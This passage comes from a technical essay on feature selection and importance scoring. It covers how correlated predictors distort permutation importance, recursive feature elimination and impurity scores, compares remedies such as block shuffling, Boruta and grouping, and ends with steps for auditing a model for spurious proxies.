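| 10 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 89% |

A group of correlated predictors becomes more informative as it grows, but each member's score falls. Even the sum of the scores falls, because shuffling one column leaves all the others intact. An independent predictor with t = 0.2 would score 0.08 while explaining only 4% of the variance. Pruning every predictor that scores below 0.05 would keep that one and discard the whole group of ten.

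If all ten predictors stopped being informative at once, as proxies for the same hospital might, the error would rise much more than any single score suggests. Shuffling all ten columns as a block, so that each patient gets another patient's full set of values, would raise the error by 1.78, about 55 times as much as shuffling one column.

The formula describes the best possible model, but Gregorutti and colleagues found that actual random forests behaved similarly on simulated data. The average scores from forests of 1,000 trees followed the formula as the correlation rose and as the group grew to 62 predictors. The researchers knew of no proof that a forest's scores converge to these values when the predictors are correlated, so this evidence comes only from simulation.

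The formula also does not apply to classification accuracy, because shuffling lowers accuracy only if it changes the predicted class. Gregorutti and colleagues give a version for logistic models that uses the average squared change in the log-odds, which again equals twice the variance of the predictor's contribution. In the four-predictor example, this measure ranks the predictors in the same order as their squared weights.

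These results are compatible with those of Hooker and Mentch, whose forests ranked two correlated predictors too high, because the two studies hold different things fixed. Hooker and Mentch, who attributed the high rankings to unfamiliar combinations of inputs, gave the correlated predictors the same weight as three independent ones, so the formula assigns all five the same importance. Gregorutti and colleagues fixed each predictor's covariance with the outcome, so the correlated predictors have smaller weights. An analyst who finds correlated predictors in a real table can't tell whether their scores are too low or too high without knowing which of these effects is stronger.

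### Negative correlation

If c is negative, the denominator shrinks and the importance rises. Two predictors with t = 0.3 score 0.18 each if they are uncorrelated, and 0.72 each if their correlation is −0.5. With a negative correlation, a high value of one tends to come with a low value of the other, so their effects partly cancel. The fitted weights are therefore larger, and shuffling either predictor increases the model's error more.

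König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give an example in which a predictor seems useless on its own. Students get four exam points for doing their homework and two for attending a review session. Half the students do their homework and half attend the session, but those who do their homework tend to skip the session, so only a quarter of students do both or neither. Students who attend average three points, the same as those who don't, because fewer of them have done their homework. Attendance alone therefore explains none of the variance in points. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the total variance of 3, and the two together explain all of it.

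### Group size and rank reversals

Toloşi and Lengauer observed both effects in simulations in 2011, before there was a formula for them. According to Gregorutti and colleagues, Toloşi and Lengauer found that a predictor's score depends on the size of its correlated group, and that the most informative correlated predictors can score lower than a less informative one.

Gregorutti and colleagues adapted their design, which imitates genetic data, for 100 cases and 250 predictors. The label depends on two hidden variables, U and V, and slightly more on U. The model's only inputs are noisy copies: 100 of U, 100 of V and 50 of an irrelevant variable. They made each copy by adding noise to a random fifth of the cases. Any one copy of U is easy to replace, because 99 others carry nearly the same information.

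Another of their simulations produced the rank reversal in a classification task, where the formula doesn't strictly apply. The data had four groups of 15 predictors, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, plus ten independent predictors and 430 irrelevant ones. The independent predictors were designed to be the least informative of the relevant ones, but at least one of them scored higher than the third correlated group in the forest's ranking.

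Unequal group sizes can also distort a ranking when all the predictors are equally informative. In a third simulation, every relevant predictor had t = 0.3 and the correlation within groups was 0.9, but some groups had five members and others had 15. A group of five explains 9.8% of the variance and a group of 15 explains 9.9%, so the groups are almost equally useful. But the formula gives members of the smaller groups nearly nine times the importance of members of the larger ones (0.0085 against 0.0010).

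### Linear weights and tree scores

The squared weights that RFE uses with a linear model shrink in the same way. Gregorutti and colleagues point out that, for standardised predictors, the squared weight is half the permutation importance in the formula above.

When predictors are exact copies, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and how that sum is divided depends on the training method. An SVM divides it evenly because it minimises the sum of the squared weights. Splitting a weight of 1 evenly between two copies gives a sum of squares of 1/2, while putting it all on one copy gives 1. Gregorutti and colleagues cite work showing that the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one of several correlated predictors at random and discard most of the others. A predictor may therefore get a weight of zero in a lasso model by chance.

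A decision tree repeatedly splits the cases, each time by the value of one predictor, so that the outcome varies less within the resulting groups. A predictor's impurity score, an importance score specific to trees, is the total reduction in variance from the splits that use it. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) proves that when two correlated predictors contribute to an outcome, only the sum of their impurity scores is fixed, and how it is divided between them depends on the tree.

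We can use the paper's model to calculate how much the importance scores of two correlated predictors can differ. Suppose the outcome includes X₁ + X₂, where both predictors are between 0 and 1 and always in the same half of that range. They vary independently within each half, so their overall correlation is 0.75. The first split can use either predictor to separate the low half from the high half, which reduces the variance by 0.25. Later splits add 0.021 to each predictor's score. The predictor used for the first split therefore scores 0.271 and the other scores 0.021, although the tree is equally accurate whichever is used.

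A random forest averages over many trees, so each predictor would score about 0.146 if half the trees split first on one predictor and half on the other. This score is more stable than one from a single tree, but it is still only about half of what either predictor explains alone. Unlike permutation importances, the impurity scores of a correlated group do not shrink in total, so the ranking still contains the group's information, divided among its members.

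### Dilution and substitution

Correlation can make a useful predictor look dispensable in two ways. In dilution, a single trained model spreads its weight over several correlated predictors, so each gets a low score. In substitution, the analyst deletes a predictor and retrains, and the new model recovers the lost information from the remaining predictors.

Each of the twin predictors has a weight of 0.37 when both are in the model, compared with 0.70 alone, so the fixed model's importance scores are diluted. If the analyst deletes one twin and retrains, the other's weight rises to 0.70, and the explained variance falls by only 0.03.

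Substitution can also occur without dilution. In the four-predictor example, the scanner's weight is 2.20 with or without the ward code in the table, yet a model retrained without the scanner uses the ward code to make up most of the loss.

Deleting two predictors together reveals what deleting each one alone misses. The table below uses the best possible model for the remaining predictors. Results for B are the same as for A.

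| Deleted predictors | Sum of the separate losses (points) | Loss when deleted together (points) |
|---|---|---|
| S and P | 1.28 | 12.8 |
| A and S | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| A and P | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| A and B | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Deleting S and P together causes a loss ten times as large as we would expect from deleting each one separately. Deleting both clinical signs causes a smaller loss than we would expect, because once one is gone, the other no longer affects any prediction.

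A low score or a small loss in performance after removal therefore doesn't show that a model makes no use of the signal a predictor shares with others. The majority vote of A, B and S follows the scanner whenever the signs disagree, even though deleting either column that carries the scanner's signal reduces performance very little. An auditor who concluded from this small loss that the scanner hardly matters would be wrong about both the original model and its replacement.

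The value of the ward code likewise depends on which other predictors the model has. Adding it to a model with no predictors raises accuracy by 36 points. Adding it to A and B raises accuracy by 11.5 points, and adding it to any set that includes S has no effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) defines a predictor's redundancy as its gain on its own minus its smallest gain in any combination. If loss is measured by the error rate, the ward code's redundancy is 36 points, which equals its entire gain on its own.

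*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) divides a predictor's importance into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, and identifies the other predictors involved in the last two. An auditor could use this breakdown to find which column is replacing a deleted one, though the result depends on the type of model.

Real data contain similar cases. König and colleagues predicted the quality ratings of 6,496 wines from ten chemical measurements. Citric acidity was one of the best single predictors of quality, but it seemed irrelevant when they measured how much worse the predictions became without it, because it shared most of its information with volatile acidity.

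Whether a low score is an error depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Disentangled Feature Importance* accepts that drop-and-retrain correctly treats shared information as redundant when the aim is to select predictors. The same score is misleading when someone uses it to judge which predictors carry information about the outcome.

Chavent, Lacaille and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Handling Correlations in Random Forests*, and their simulation shows why it matters. Two predictors had no effect of their own on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with one that did. A weak independent predictor also affected the outcome. Its squared correlation with the outcome was 0.06, compared with 0.11 for each of the two predictors with no effect. The forest's permutation importances were 0.063 for the weak predictor and 0.061 and 0.074 for the two with no effect.

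Chavent and colleagues want a score to reflect how closely a predictor is related to the outcome, and by that standard the companions' scores are too low. The scores are too high for someone who wants to know which predictors the best possible model needs, since that model would give the companions no weight. An auditor who wants to know whether this particular forest uses the companions can tell from their positive scores that it does.

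### Predictors that matter only together

Some predictors are informative only in combination. Suppose a diagnosis is "yes" exactly when two independent yes/no tests give different results, and each test is positive half the time. Either test alone matches the diagnosis in 50% of cases, which is no better than guessing, but the two together determine it.

Both tests score zero when predictors are ranked individually, and both get zero weight in a linear model. In a decision tree, the first split doesn't reduce impurity, because half of the patients on each side still have the disease. The second split then perfectly separates the patients with the disease from those without it. The test that the tree happens to use first therefore gets an impurity score of zero, and the other test is credited with the whole reduction. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* proves a related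 result. When the outcome is a product of the predictors, different trees can give the same predictor different scores, even with unlimited data.

Permutation importance and drop-and-retrain do better here, because if the model has learned the rule, shuffling or deleting either test lowers accuracy by 50 points. But drop-and-retrain fails when the table also contains a copy of each test. Deleting any one of the four columns then doesn't lower accuracy, even though the model depends entirely on the combination of the two tests.

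Conversely, a high score doesn't show that a predictor is informative by itself. In data on 20,433 Californian districts, König and colleagues found that longitude and latitude had the highest drop-and-retrain scores for predicting house prices. Neither is much use alone, but together they identify a district's location. Closeness to the ocean predicts prices fairly well by itself but got a low score, because the two coordinates can replace it.

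Interaction and redundancy can cancel out. König and colleagues compare two artificial datasets. In the first, the outcome is the sum of two independent predictors. In the second, the predictors have a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome also includes a multiple of their product. In both, each predictor alone explains half the variance and the two together explain all of it, so backward elimination scored by explained variance would produce the same curve for both.

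König and colleagues tell such cases apart by fitting an additional model that can only add up the predictors' separate contributions. The full model's gain in accuracy over this additive model measures the interaction. In the second dataset, the interaction accounts for 26% of the variance, and the overlap between the predictors exactly offsets it.

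## Which repairs work when predictors are correlated

The simplest repair is to recompute the importance scores after every removal, as RFE does. In fixed-ranking elimination, the analyst scores all the predictors only once, using the full model, and removes them in order of score, retraining only to measure accuracy.

In the four-predictor example, the two methods remove the predictors in the same order. The orders differ if we replace the ward code with S′, an exact copy of the scanner column. Such a copy could occur if two hospital databases both record the scanner. A logistic regression that divides the scanner's weight evenly between the two columns gives each 1.10, less than the 1.39 for each clinical sign.

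| Predictors left | Fixed ranking | Accuracy | RFE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, S, S′ | 92.8% | A, B, S, S′ | 92.8% |
| 3 | A, B, S | 92.8% | A, B, S | 92.8% |
| 2 | A, B | 80.0% | B, S | 90.0% |
| 1 | B | 80.0% | S | 90.0% |

The fixed ranking puts both copies at the bottom, so it removes them before either clinical sign. RFE removes one copy, and the weight of the other then rises to 2.20, the highest in the model. An auditor who used the fixed ranking and looked only at the last two predictors might conclude that the model needs only the clinical signs. The only warning would be the 12.8-point fall in accuracy when the second copy is removed.

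### Recursive and fixed rankings compared

Gregorutti and colleagues compared the two methods using random forests on five kinds of simulated data, with 100 runs of each. Each tree in a forest is trained on a random sample of the cases, so testing the trees on the cases left out of their samples gives an estimate of the forest's error, called the out-of-bag error. They used this error to choose the number of predictors, then measured the chosen model's error on separate test cases. They also tested models with only five predictors.

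| Simulation | Predictors | Cases | Best size: RFE | Best size: fixed | Five predictors: RFE | Five predictors: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six relevant predictors, weakly correlated | 200 | 100 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 2. Two relevant groups of 100 | 250 | 100 | 11.1% | 10.4% | 11.8% | 18.8% |
| 3. Four relevant groups of 15, ten independent predictors | 500 | 250 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 20.6% | 27.0% |
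| 4. Twenty groups of 40, with one relevant predictor in each | 800 | 100 | 43.7% | 41.4% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| 5. Four relevant groups of 5 and two of 15 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.493 | 0.490 | 0.681 | 0.778 |

(Simulation 5 predicts a number, so its figures are mean squared errors. The others are shares of cases misclassified.)

With the best number of predictors, the two methods are about equally accurate. With five predictors, RFE has a clearly lower error in simulations 2, 3 and 5, all of which have strongly correlated groups. In simulations 2 and 3, the gaps are 6 to 7 percentage points and the standard error of each average is about half a point or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Simulation 1 has little correlation for RFE to correct. In simulation 4, both methods are wrong nearly half the time.

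In simulation 2, the fixed ranking needed about 60 predictors to reach its lowest error, while RFE needed fewer than 20. Noisy scores don't explain the difference, since Gregorutti and colleagues averaged the ranking over 20 forests.

The difference was larger on real satellite images. The task was to identify the type of land in a pixel, such as red soil or a cotton crop, from 36 measurements, one in each of four spectral bands for the pixel and its eight neighbours. Measurements in the same band are strongly correlated. With five predictors, the error was 13% for RFE and 48% for the fixed ranking. In 100 runs, the fixed ranking's top ten never included any of the nine measurements from one band. RFE included the central pixel's measurement in that band in 54 runs.

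### Evidence for a fixed ranking

Svetnik, Liaw and colleagues (2004), in *Application of Breiman's Random Forest to Modeling Structure-Activity Relationships of Pharmaceutical Molecules*, came to the opposite conclusion. According to the caret manual, they showed that recomputing the ranking at every step made random forests less accurate. Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés (2005), in *Variable selection from random forests*, kept their ranking fixed because Svetnik and colleagues had mentioned severe overfitting from recalculating it. The overfitting may occur because every new ranking uses the same training cases. As weaker predictors disappear, the forest relies more on those that match the label by luck, and their scores rise.

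Gregorutti and colleagues object that this finding came from a real data set, ignored correlation between predictors, and was not confirmed by simulations. But their own results slightly support it. When they chose the model size with the lowest out-of-bag error, the fixed ranking had a lower test error than the recomputed one in all five simulations. When they chose the size using a separate validation set, the fixed ranking did better in only two. The differences are small, so recomputing may cause a little overfitting, which a separate validation set helps to control.

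An earlier paper from the same group at the drug company Merck suggests when a fixed ranking is good enough. In *Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship Modeling Using Leo Breiman's Random Forest*, Tong, Svetnik and Liaw (2003) predicted whether a certain protein carries a drug across the cell membrane, using 186 compounds and 1,522 yes/no descriptors of chemical structure. They ranked the descriptors once in each training fold, then repeatedly removed the lower half. The error stayed about the same until 191 descriptors were left, then rose. They did not try recomputing the ranking, so the result doesn't show which method is better, but it fits the simulations, where recomputing matters mainly for small sets.

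Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés also got small sets from a fixed ranking, usually fewer than 50 genes. They describe the error rates as mostly comparable, within sampling error, to those of forests that used all the genes. But when they kept the set with the lowest out-of-bag error, the estimated error was higher in seven of their ten data sets than it was with all the genes.

As a compromise, Gregorutti and colleagues suggest following a fixed ranking at first and recomputing it towards the end, when most of the irrelevant predictors are gone. This would save time, but it could discard a whole correlated group before the recomputing starts. Following the fixed ranking of the satellite measurements could have eliminated one of the four bands this way.

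### When recomputing fails

Darst and colleagues tested RFE on a much larger table, with 356,341 predictors for 680 people. The predictors were genotypes and methylation sites, where chemical marks on DNA can affect how genes work. The outcome was a simulated change in blood fats in response to a fictitious drug. Five genetic variants influenced the outcome, each in combination with a nearby methylation site.

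They compared the ranking from a single random forest with that from RFE, which removed the lowest-scoring 3% of predictors at a time and trained 324 forests. The single forest took about 6 hours and RFE took about 148. A percentile of 99 in the table below means the variant ranked above 99% of the predictors.

| Chromosome of the causal variant | Correlated neighbours | Percentile in the single forest | Percentile in RFE |
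|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | few | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 6 | few | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| 8 | many | 85.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | many | 99.2 | 7.3 |
| 17 | a few, moderately correlated | 96.9 | 44.9 |

RFE ranked the causal variants' correlated neighbours lower than the single forest had, as intended. But it also lowered the ranks of causal variants that had many such neighbours. Darst and colleagues conclude that RFE may not suit data with many highly correlated predictors.

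The importance formula from the previous section shows how RFE can lose a whole group. Take 100 predictors that each have a covariance of 0.5 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with one another:

| Members left in the group | Importance of each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00006 |
| 50 | 0.00025 |
| 25 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.0060 |
| 3 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Removing half of a correlated group barely raises the scores of the other half. Almost all of the increase comes when only a few members are left. Measured scores also contain random error, and if this is around 0.001, the members look like irrelevant predictors until about 25 remain. Since members of a group tend to have similar scores, many can be removed in the same batch. Darst and colleagues' first batch contained about 10,690 predictors, enough to hold many such groups. The remaining members' scores rise only when the analyst trains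 the next forest, which is too late if the batch contained the entire group.

Dilution probably doesn't fully explain their results, though. The final ranks imply that RFE removed the variants on chromosomes 8 and 10 in its third round, after discarding only 6% of the predictors. The chromosome 10 variant fell from the top 1% in the first forest to the bottom 3% in the third. Losing some of its neighbours in between should have raised its score, so random variation between forests seems a more likely cause of the drop. The first forest was also a poor basis for ranking predictors, because it explained none of the variation in the outcome among people left out of training.

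Two of the causal methylation sites also fell, from above the 97th percentile to below the 35th, although neither was highly correlated with any other predictor. Darst and colleagues suggest that these sites are hard for forests to detect because they affect the outcome only in combination with a variant. They ran both methods a second time and got generally consistent results, which is evidence against chance as the main cause. They tested one simulated data set with five causal variants, and say that more variants with strong effects would give firmer evidence.

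### When RFE finds the right inputs

RFE did much better in a physics simulation. In a glassy liquid, particles mostly stay in place and occasionally rearrange. Physicists have trained linear SVMs to predict rearrangements from the positions of nearby particles, and have interpreted the SVM's output as the energy barrier a particle must cross to move. *Machine learning that predicts well may not learn the correct physical descriptions of glassy systems* (Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, 2024) tested this interpretation on artificial data with known barriers.

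The barrier was a weighted sum of ten independent inputs. Swain and colleagues then added ten inputs that were calculated from the original ten by a nonlinear formula and had no effect of their own on the barrier. With all 20 inputs, the SVM underestimated the size of the barriers even after training on a million cases. Such errors were hard to detect from its accuracy. In a related test with only 1,000 training cases and none of the added inputs, the SVM underestimated the barriers by nearly 15%, yet its accuracy was 94%, one point below the best they achieved.

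They therefore ran RFE and recorded both the accuracy and the variance of the inferred barriers. The variance of the true barriers is the sum of the variance that the SVM's output explains and the variance that it misses, so an SVM that relies on the wrong inputs produces barriers that vary too little. The variance of the inferred barriers peaked when RFE had kept the true number of inputs. Accuracy peaked there too, but its peak was broader and would have been harder to locate.

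The conditions were far easier than those in the genetic study, with 20 inputs instead of 356,341, many more training cases, and no large group of near-copies to lose. The true inputs were also the best ones for a linear model. In the four-predictor example, the scanner is the best single predictor, so the same procedure keeps it even though it is spurious.

### Removing correlated groups together

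Treating correlated predictors as a single unit prevents them from masking one another's importance. In the four-predictor example, the analyst would group S with P and leave A and B separate. Removing either A or B lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, while removing the group lowers it by 12.8, so backward elimination keeps the group until last.

The main difficulty is deciding which predictors to group. S and P correlate at 0.90, but the scanner also correlates at 0.48 with each clinical sign. If the analyst linked every pair with a correlation above 0.45, all four predictors would form one group, and the analyst would learn nothing about the scanner by removing that group.

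The signs correlate with the scanner only because they all follow the diagnosis. The analyst can remove this effect by calculating the correlations separately for sick and healthy patients. The correlation between S and P is then 0.78 in each class, and every other correlation is zero. The separation would be less clean in real data.

Chavent and colleagues automate the grouping with a method that clusters predictors by correlation, summarises each cluster with one synthetic variable, and builds an importance measure on the clusters. They illustrate its effectiveness with simulations. A cluster's score doesn't show which of its predictors a model uses, so an auditor still has to examine them individually.

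Grouping by pairwise correlation can also miss a proxy made up of several columns, such as columns that identify a hospital only when combined. Someone who knows how the data were collected may have to add such groups by hand.

Another approach is to keep one member of each correlated group and discard the rest before elimination starts. A textbook chapter co-written by the developer of caret recommends this for RFE with random forests and other tree-based models. But the chapter also reports that, on data about Parkinson's disease, filtering predictors to bring every pairwise correlation below 0.50 lowered RFE's AUC by 0.064 (confidence interval 0.037 to 0.091). The numerically best size without the filter was 377 predictors, while the filtered model could probably do about as well with around 30 as with its larger sets.

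Filtering can hide a predictor from an audit. In the four-predictor example, it would delete either S or P. If it deleted S, the elimination would start with A, B and P at 91.5%, and the scanner would never appear in the results. An auditor who filters therefore needs to record the deleted columns and the columns that stand in for them.

If the table is so large that the analyst must remove predictors in batches, the analyst can check each batch before discarding it. If a correlated group would disappear completely, the analyst puts its highest-scoring member back. In the four-predictor example, where removing two predictors at a time discards both S and P, putting S back keeps accuracy at 92.8% instead of 80.0%. Calculating the correlations can take a lot of computation for hundreds of thousands of columns, but the check adds little more.

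### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional permutation shuffles a predictor's values only among cases that are similar on the correlated predictors. For the scanner, the analyst would shuffle S only among patients who share a ward code. S and P still agree for 95% of patients, so the model receives no unfamiliar combinations of the two.

Strobl and colleagues developed a version for random forests. According to Gregorutti and colleagues, it performs well with few predictors but takes too much computation to be practical with several hundred.

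It can also hide what an auditor is looking for. The table below gives the accuracy lost, in points, for the two hospitals' models. One model uses A, B and S, and the other uses A, B and P.

| What the analyst shuffles | Model with A, B and S | Model with A, B and P |
|---|---|---|
| S, across all patients | 12.8 | 0 |
| S, among patients with the same P | 2.4 | 0 |
| P, across all patients | 0 | 11.5 |
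| P, among patients with the same S | 0 | 0 |
| S and P as a block, across all patients | 12.8 | 11.5 |

For the model with A, B and S, the conditional shuffle reduces the scanner's importance from 12.8 points to 2.4. A shuffled value still matches the ward code in 95% of cases, so it matches the diagnosis in 82.4%.

The result is worse for the other model. Its ward code gets a conditional importance of exactly zero, even though ordinary shuffling lowers performance by 11.5 points. The ward code (P) is only a noisy copy of the scanner (S), so shuffling it among patients with the same scanner replaces it with an equally good noisy copy. The zero correctly shows that the ward code carries no information beyond the scanner, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the ward code.

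Shuffling S and P as a block keeps the two columns consistent with each other, as the conditional shuffle does, but unlike the conditional shuffle, it reveals the full reliance of both models. It can still create unlikely combinations of these columns with the clinical signs.

### Repeating the elimination on resamples

A single elimination doesn't show how easily it could have selected different predictors. Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés therefore repeated their selection on bootstrap samples, which draw cases from the original data at random with replacement, and counted how often each gene selected in the original data was selected again. They were concerned that many sets of genes with few genes in common can predict equally well. They write that most papers on selection methods don't check for this and so encourage false trust in the biological meaning of the selected genes.

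Interchangeable predictors can still look unimportant when we count how often each one survives elimination, so it helps to count how often at least one member of each correlated group survives.

Repetition also can't correct a method that makes the same mistake every time. The fixed ranking of the satellite measurements left one band out of its top ten in all 100 runs. The recursive version selected that band often and was far more accurate with five predictors, so anyone who took the fixed ranking's count of zero as strong evidence that the band was useless would have been misled.

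The main drawback is computing time. Each run of the genetic analysis took 148 hours, so 100 repeats would have taken more than a year and a half on the same server. Computing time is much less of an obstacle for a table with a few dozen columns.

### Methods that look for every relevant predictor

Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés distinguish two reasons for selecting genes. A clinic that wants a cheap diagnostic test needs the smallest set that predicts well, so it should leave out redundant genes. A researcher who wants to find the genes involved in a disease needs all of them, including highly correlated ones. An audit is closer to the researcher's task, because an auditor who misses a proxy may leave a spurious signal in the model.

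Boruta, an algorithm named after a Slavic forest god, looks for all the relevant predictors:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every predictor to the table. These copies, called shadow variables, have no real connection with the outcome.
2. Train a random forest on the enlarged table and compute the importance scores.
3. Compare each real predictor with the highest-scoring shadow variable, using a statistical test over several forests.
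4. Mark predictors that score significantly higher as important, and remove those that score significantly lower.
5. Repeat with new shadow variables until every predictor has a classification or the analyst reaches a set number of runs.

A predictor can pass this test even if another column could replace it. In the four-predictor example, a logistic regression gives the ward code no weight. But only some of the predictors are available at each split in a random forest, so some splits will have the ward code and a clinical sign as options but not the scanner. The ward code should therefore get a positive score in a forest.

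Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, compared RFE with Boruta and four other methods that seek all relevant predictors. Their version of RFE removed 10% of the predictors at a time and recomputed the ranking after each removal. Vita, one of the four other methods, estimates how high irrelevant predictors can score by chance. It trains one forest on each half of the data and tests it on the other half, then uses the scores at or below zero to construct the distribution of scores for irrelevant predictors.

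In the first simulation, three hidden variables determined the outcome. The data contained 5,000 predictors for 100 people, including a group of noisy copies of each hidden variable. With 50 copies in each group, Boruta found 79% of the 150 relevant predictors, Vita found 62% and RFE found 7%. With only ten copies in each group, all the methods found about 60%. Larger groups therefore greatly reduced RFE's detection rate, but not Boruta's.

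RFE is designed to find a small set of predictors and leave out redundant ones, which partly explains its low figure. It made few false selections, but the sets it chose were unstable. In a second simulation, based on correlations between real genes, Degenhardt and colleagues ran each method on pairs of data sets with the same relevant genes. RFE's two selections typically had no genes in common, while the overlap for the other methods ranged from about 70% to nearly 100%. RFE also predicted new data less accurately than the other methods, which classified every case correctly.

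They got a similar result when predicting the sex of newborns from 21,761 methylation sites, of which 815 were on the X chromosome. RFE selected two sites in each of two separate data sets, and none of the sites were the same. The other methods selected about 85% of the same sites in both data sets and misclassified fewer than 1% of the newborns. If sex were a spurious signal in some other task, a model could still infer it from many other sites after RFE's two were deleted.

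On data in which no predictor was related to the outcome, Boruta still selected four or five of the 5,000, whereas Vita typically selected none. Boruta was also slower, taking up to two hours on the real data sets, while Vita took less than six minutes. However, Vita works only when the table contains many irrelevant predictors, so Degenhardt and colleagues recommend it for large data sets and say that only Boruta also suits tables with few columns. Neither method reliably finds weak signals. In the second simulation, no method detected the genes with the smallest effects.

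### Choosing a repair for an audit

For most audits of ordinary tables, Boruta is a better starting point than RFE, because the only harm from including an extra column is the time spent checking it. The columns Boruta selects will include genuine predictors as well as spurious ones. Boruta also chooses them using random forests trained on the table, and the model under audit may use different columns.

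The auditor can then use the correlations within each class and knowledge of how the data were collected to group the listed columns. Shuffling each group as a block tests the original model, while removing the group and retraining tests a new model.

RFE is more useful later, when the hospital wants a smaller model and has already decided which columns it may use. With a few dozen columns, the analyst can remove them one at a time, recompute the ranking after each removal and repeat the process on resamples. RFE can lose a strong signal within the first few rounds when there are hundreds of thousands of columns, even if it recomputes the ranking. The analyst should therefore compare its result with the ranking from the first forest and investigate any high-ranking predictor that disappears early.

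## Testing whether a surviving predictor is spurious

Elimination produces a list of useful predictors. In the four-predictor example, the portable scanner (S) is on the list for the same reason as the clinical signs: it predicts the diagnosis in the available data. To call it spurious, an auditor needs evidence that this association will fail where people will use the model. An audit can gather that evidence in five steps:

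1. Record where each predictor comes from, including who or what recorded it, when, and why it might be related to the label.
2. Run the elimination, and keep the full order of removal as well as the surviving set.
3. List the correlated partners of every survivor, including those that the elimination has already removed.
4. Ablate each suspect together with its partners in the original model.
5. Test the model on data in which the suspected association is absent or reversed.

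It is best to record each predictor's origin before running the elimination, because it is easy to think of a reason to trust a predictor after seeing that it works. In the second step, the auditor can use Boruta's longer list instead of the surviving set.

### Tracing where predictors come from

Sometimes the table lacks information an auditor needs. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, audited a public dataset of gene activity in the blood of 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without. The participants had been recruited in separate waves, which the dataset did not list, so the auditors had to infer them. To keep wave from acting as a proxy for diagnosis, they looked only at the people with Parkinson's disease, and found that gene activity still partly reflected the wave. A model trained on these data could therefore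 pick up the wave even though no column records it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, first rank the fields in recorded internet traffic by how much information each gives about the label, then use their knowledge of network protocols to decide which of the top fields are suspect, for example because they identify a particular device. They argue that a model can exploit a field only if it is associated with the label, so shortcuts should be near the top of the ranking. The ranking is a sensible place to start, but it can miss fields that are informative only in combination.

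*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) shows how much an auditor can learn before training any model. Its dataset has 3.6 million records of network connections, some of them attacks. In six of the seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack records came from a single machine. The people who made the dataset also recorded each type of attack in its own period, so the date alone reveals a lot about the label.

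Roy and Minu then trained models on different groups of columns. They split the data by recording session, so no session was in both the training and the test set. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of attacks that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and averaged the F1 for attacks with the F1 for normal traffic. These are the results for LightGBM, a tree-based method:

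| Columns in the model | Number of columns | Average F1 | Standard deviation over three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 75 | 88.4% | 6.4 |
| Also without machine addresses | 69 | 88.1% | 6.5 |
| Traffic behaviour only | 55 | 92.6% | 8.2 |
| Traffic behaviour and timestamps | 61 | 99.3% | 0.4 |

Backward elimination based on these scores would probably keep the timestamps, even though they would be useless for detecting next year's attacks. Splitting the data by session doesn't expose the problem, because the training set still contains other sessions from the same period. Only the record of how the data were collected shows why the timestamps work so well.

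### Finding and ablating the partners

The second row of the table shows why an auditor has to look for partners. Removing the machine addresses alone barely changed the score, which rose only after Roy and Minu also removed port numbers and protocol fields. They conclude that these features also tie the models to the test network. The size of the improvement is uncertain because results varied so much between the splits.

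*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes a clearer case, also in intrusion detection. The researchers suspected that the model relied on TTL, a number in each packet that happened to reveal which machine had sent it. After they removed the TTL columns and retrained, the model still missed 96.6% of attacks in a different dataset, with an F1 of 0.05. They concluded that the misleading signal was spread over many columns, and eventually cut the table to 29 columns.

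In the four-predictor example, the elimination removes the ward code (P) first. P is the only partner of S, so the auditor has to search the full table for partners of S. Besides checking correlations, it helps to train a model to predict the suspect from all the other columns, which can reveal a proxy made up of several columns. Shuffling S and P as a block lowers the original model's accuracy by 12.8 points. This shows that the model relies on their shared signal, but it doesn't show whether that signal is spurious.

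An auditor who tests the group as a whole also doesn't have to decide which member matters most. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers audits that use SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its predictors. Suppose a proxy for a protected attribute such as race is highly correlated with a legitimate predictor of similar importance. The paper proves that an audit of a single model will then flag the proxy about half the time, depending on the random seed used in training. It recommends averaging over many models, which is good advice for learning about the data, but a hospital with one installed model should use the block test instead.

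### Testing where the association fails

Suppose another clinic sends its portable scanner out to screen healthy people and examines sick patients on a fixed machine. S now matches the diagnosis in only 10% of cases. P still agrees with S in 95% of cases, so P matches the diagnosis in 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of cases. The clinical signs are as reliable as before, and sick patients still make up half of those examined.

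The table compares the original model with retrained versions. None of these models had further training at the new clinic. The middle column is for a clinic where the scanner is unrelated to the diagnosis.

| Model | Original data | S matches in 50% of cases | S matches in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (A, B, S) | 92.8% | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without S (A, B, P) | 91.5% | 80.0% | 68.5% |
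| Retrained without S and P (A, B) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Last survivor of the elimination (S) | 90.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

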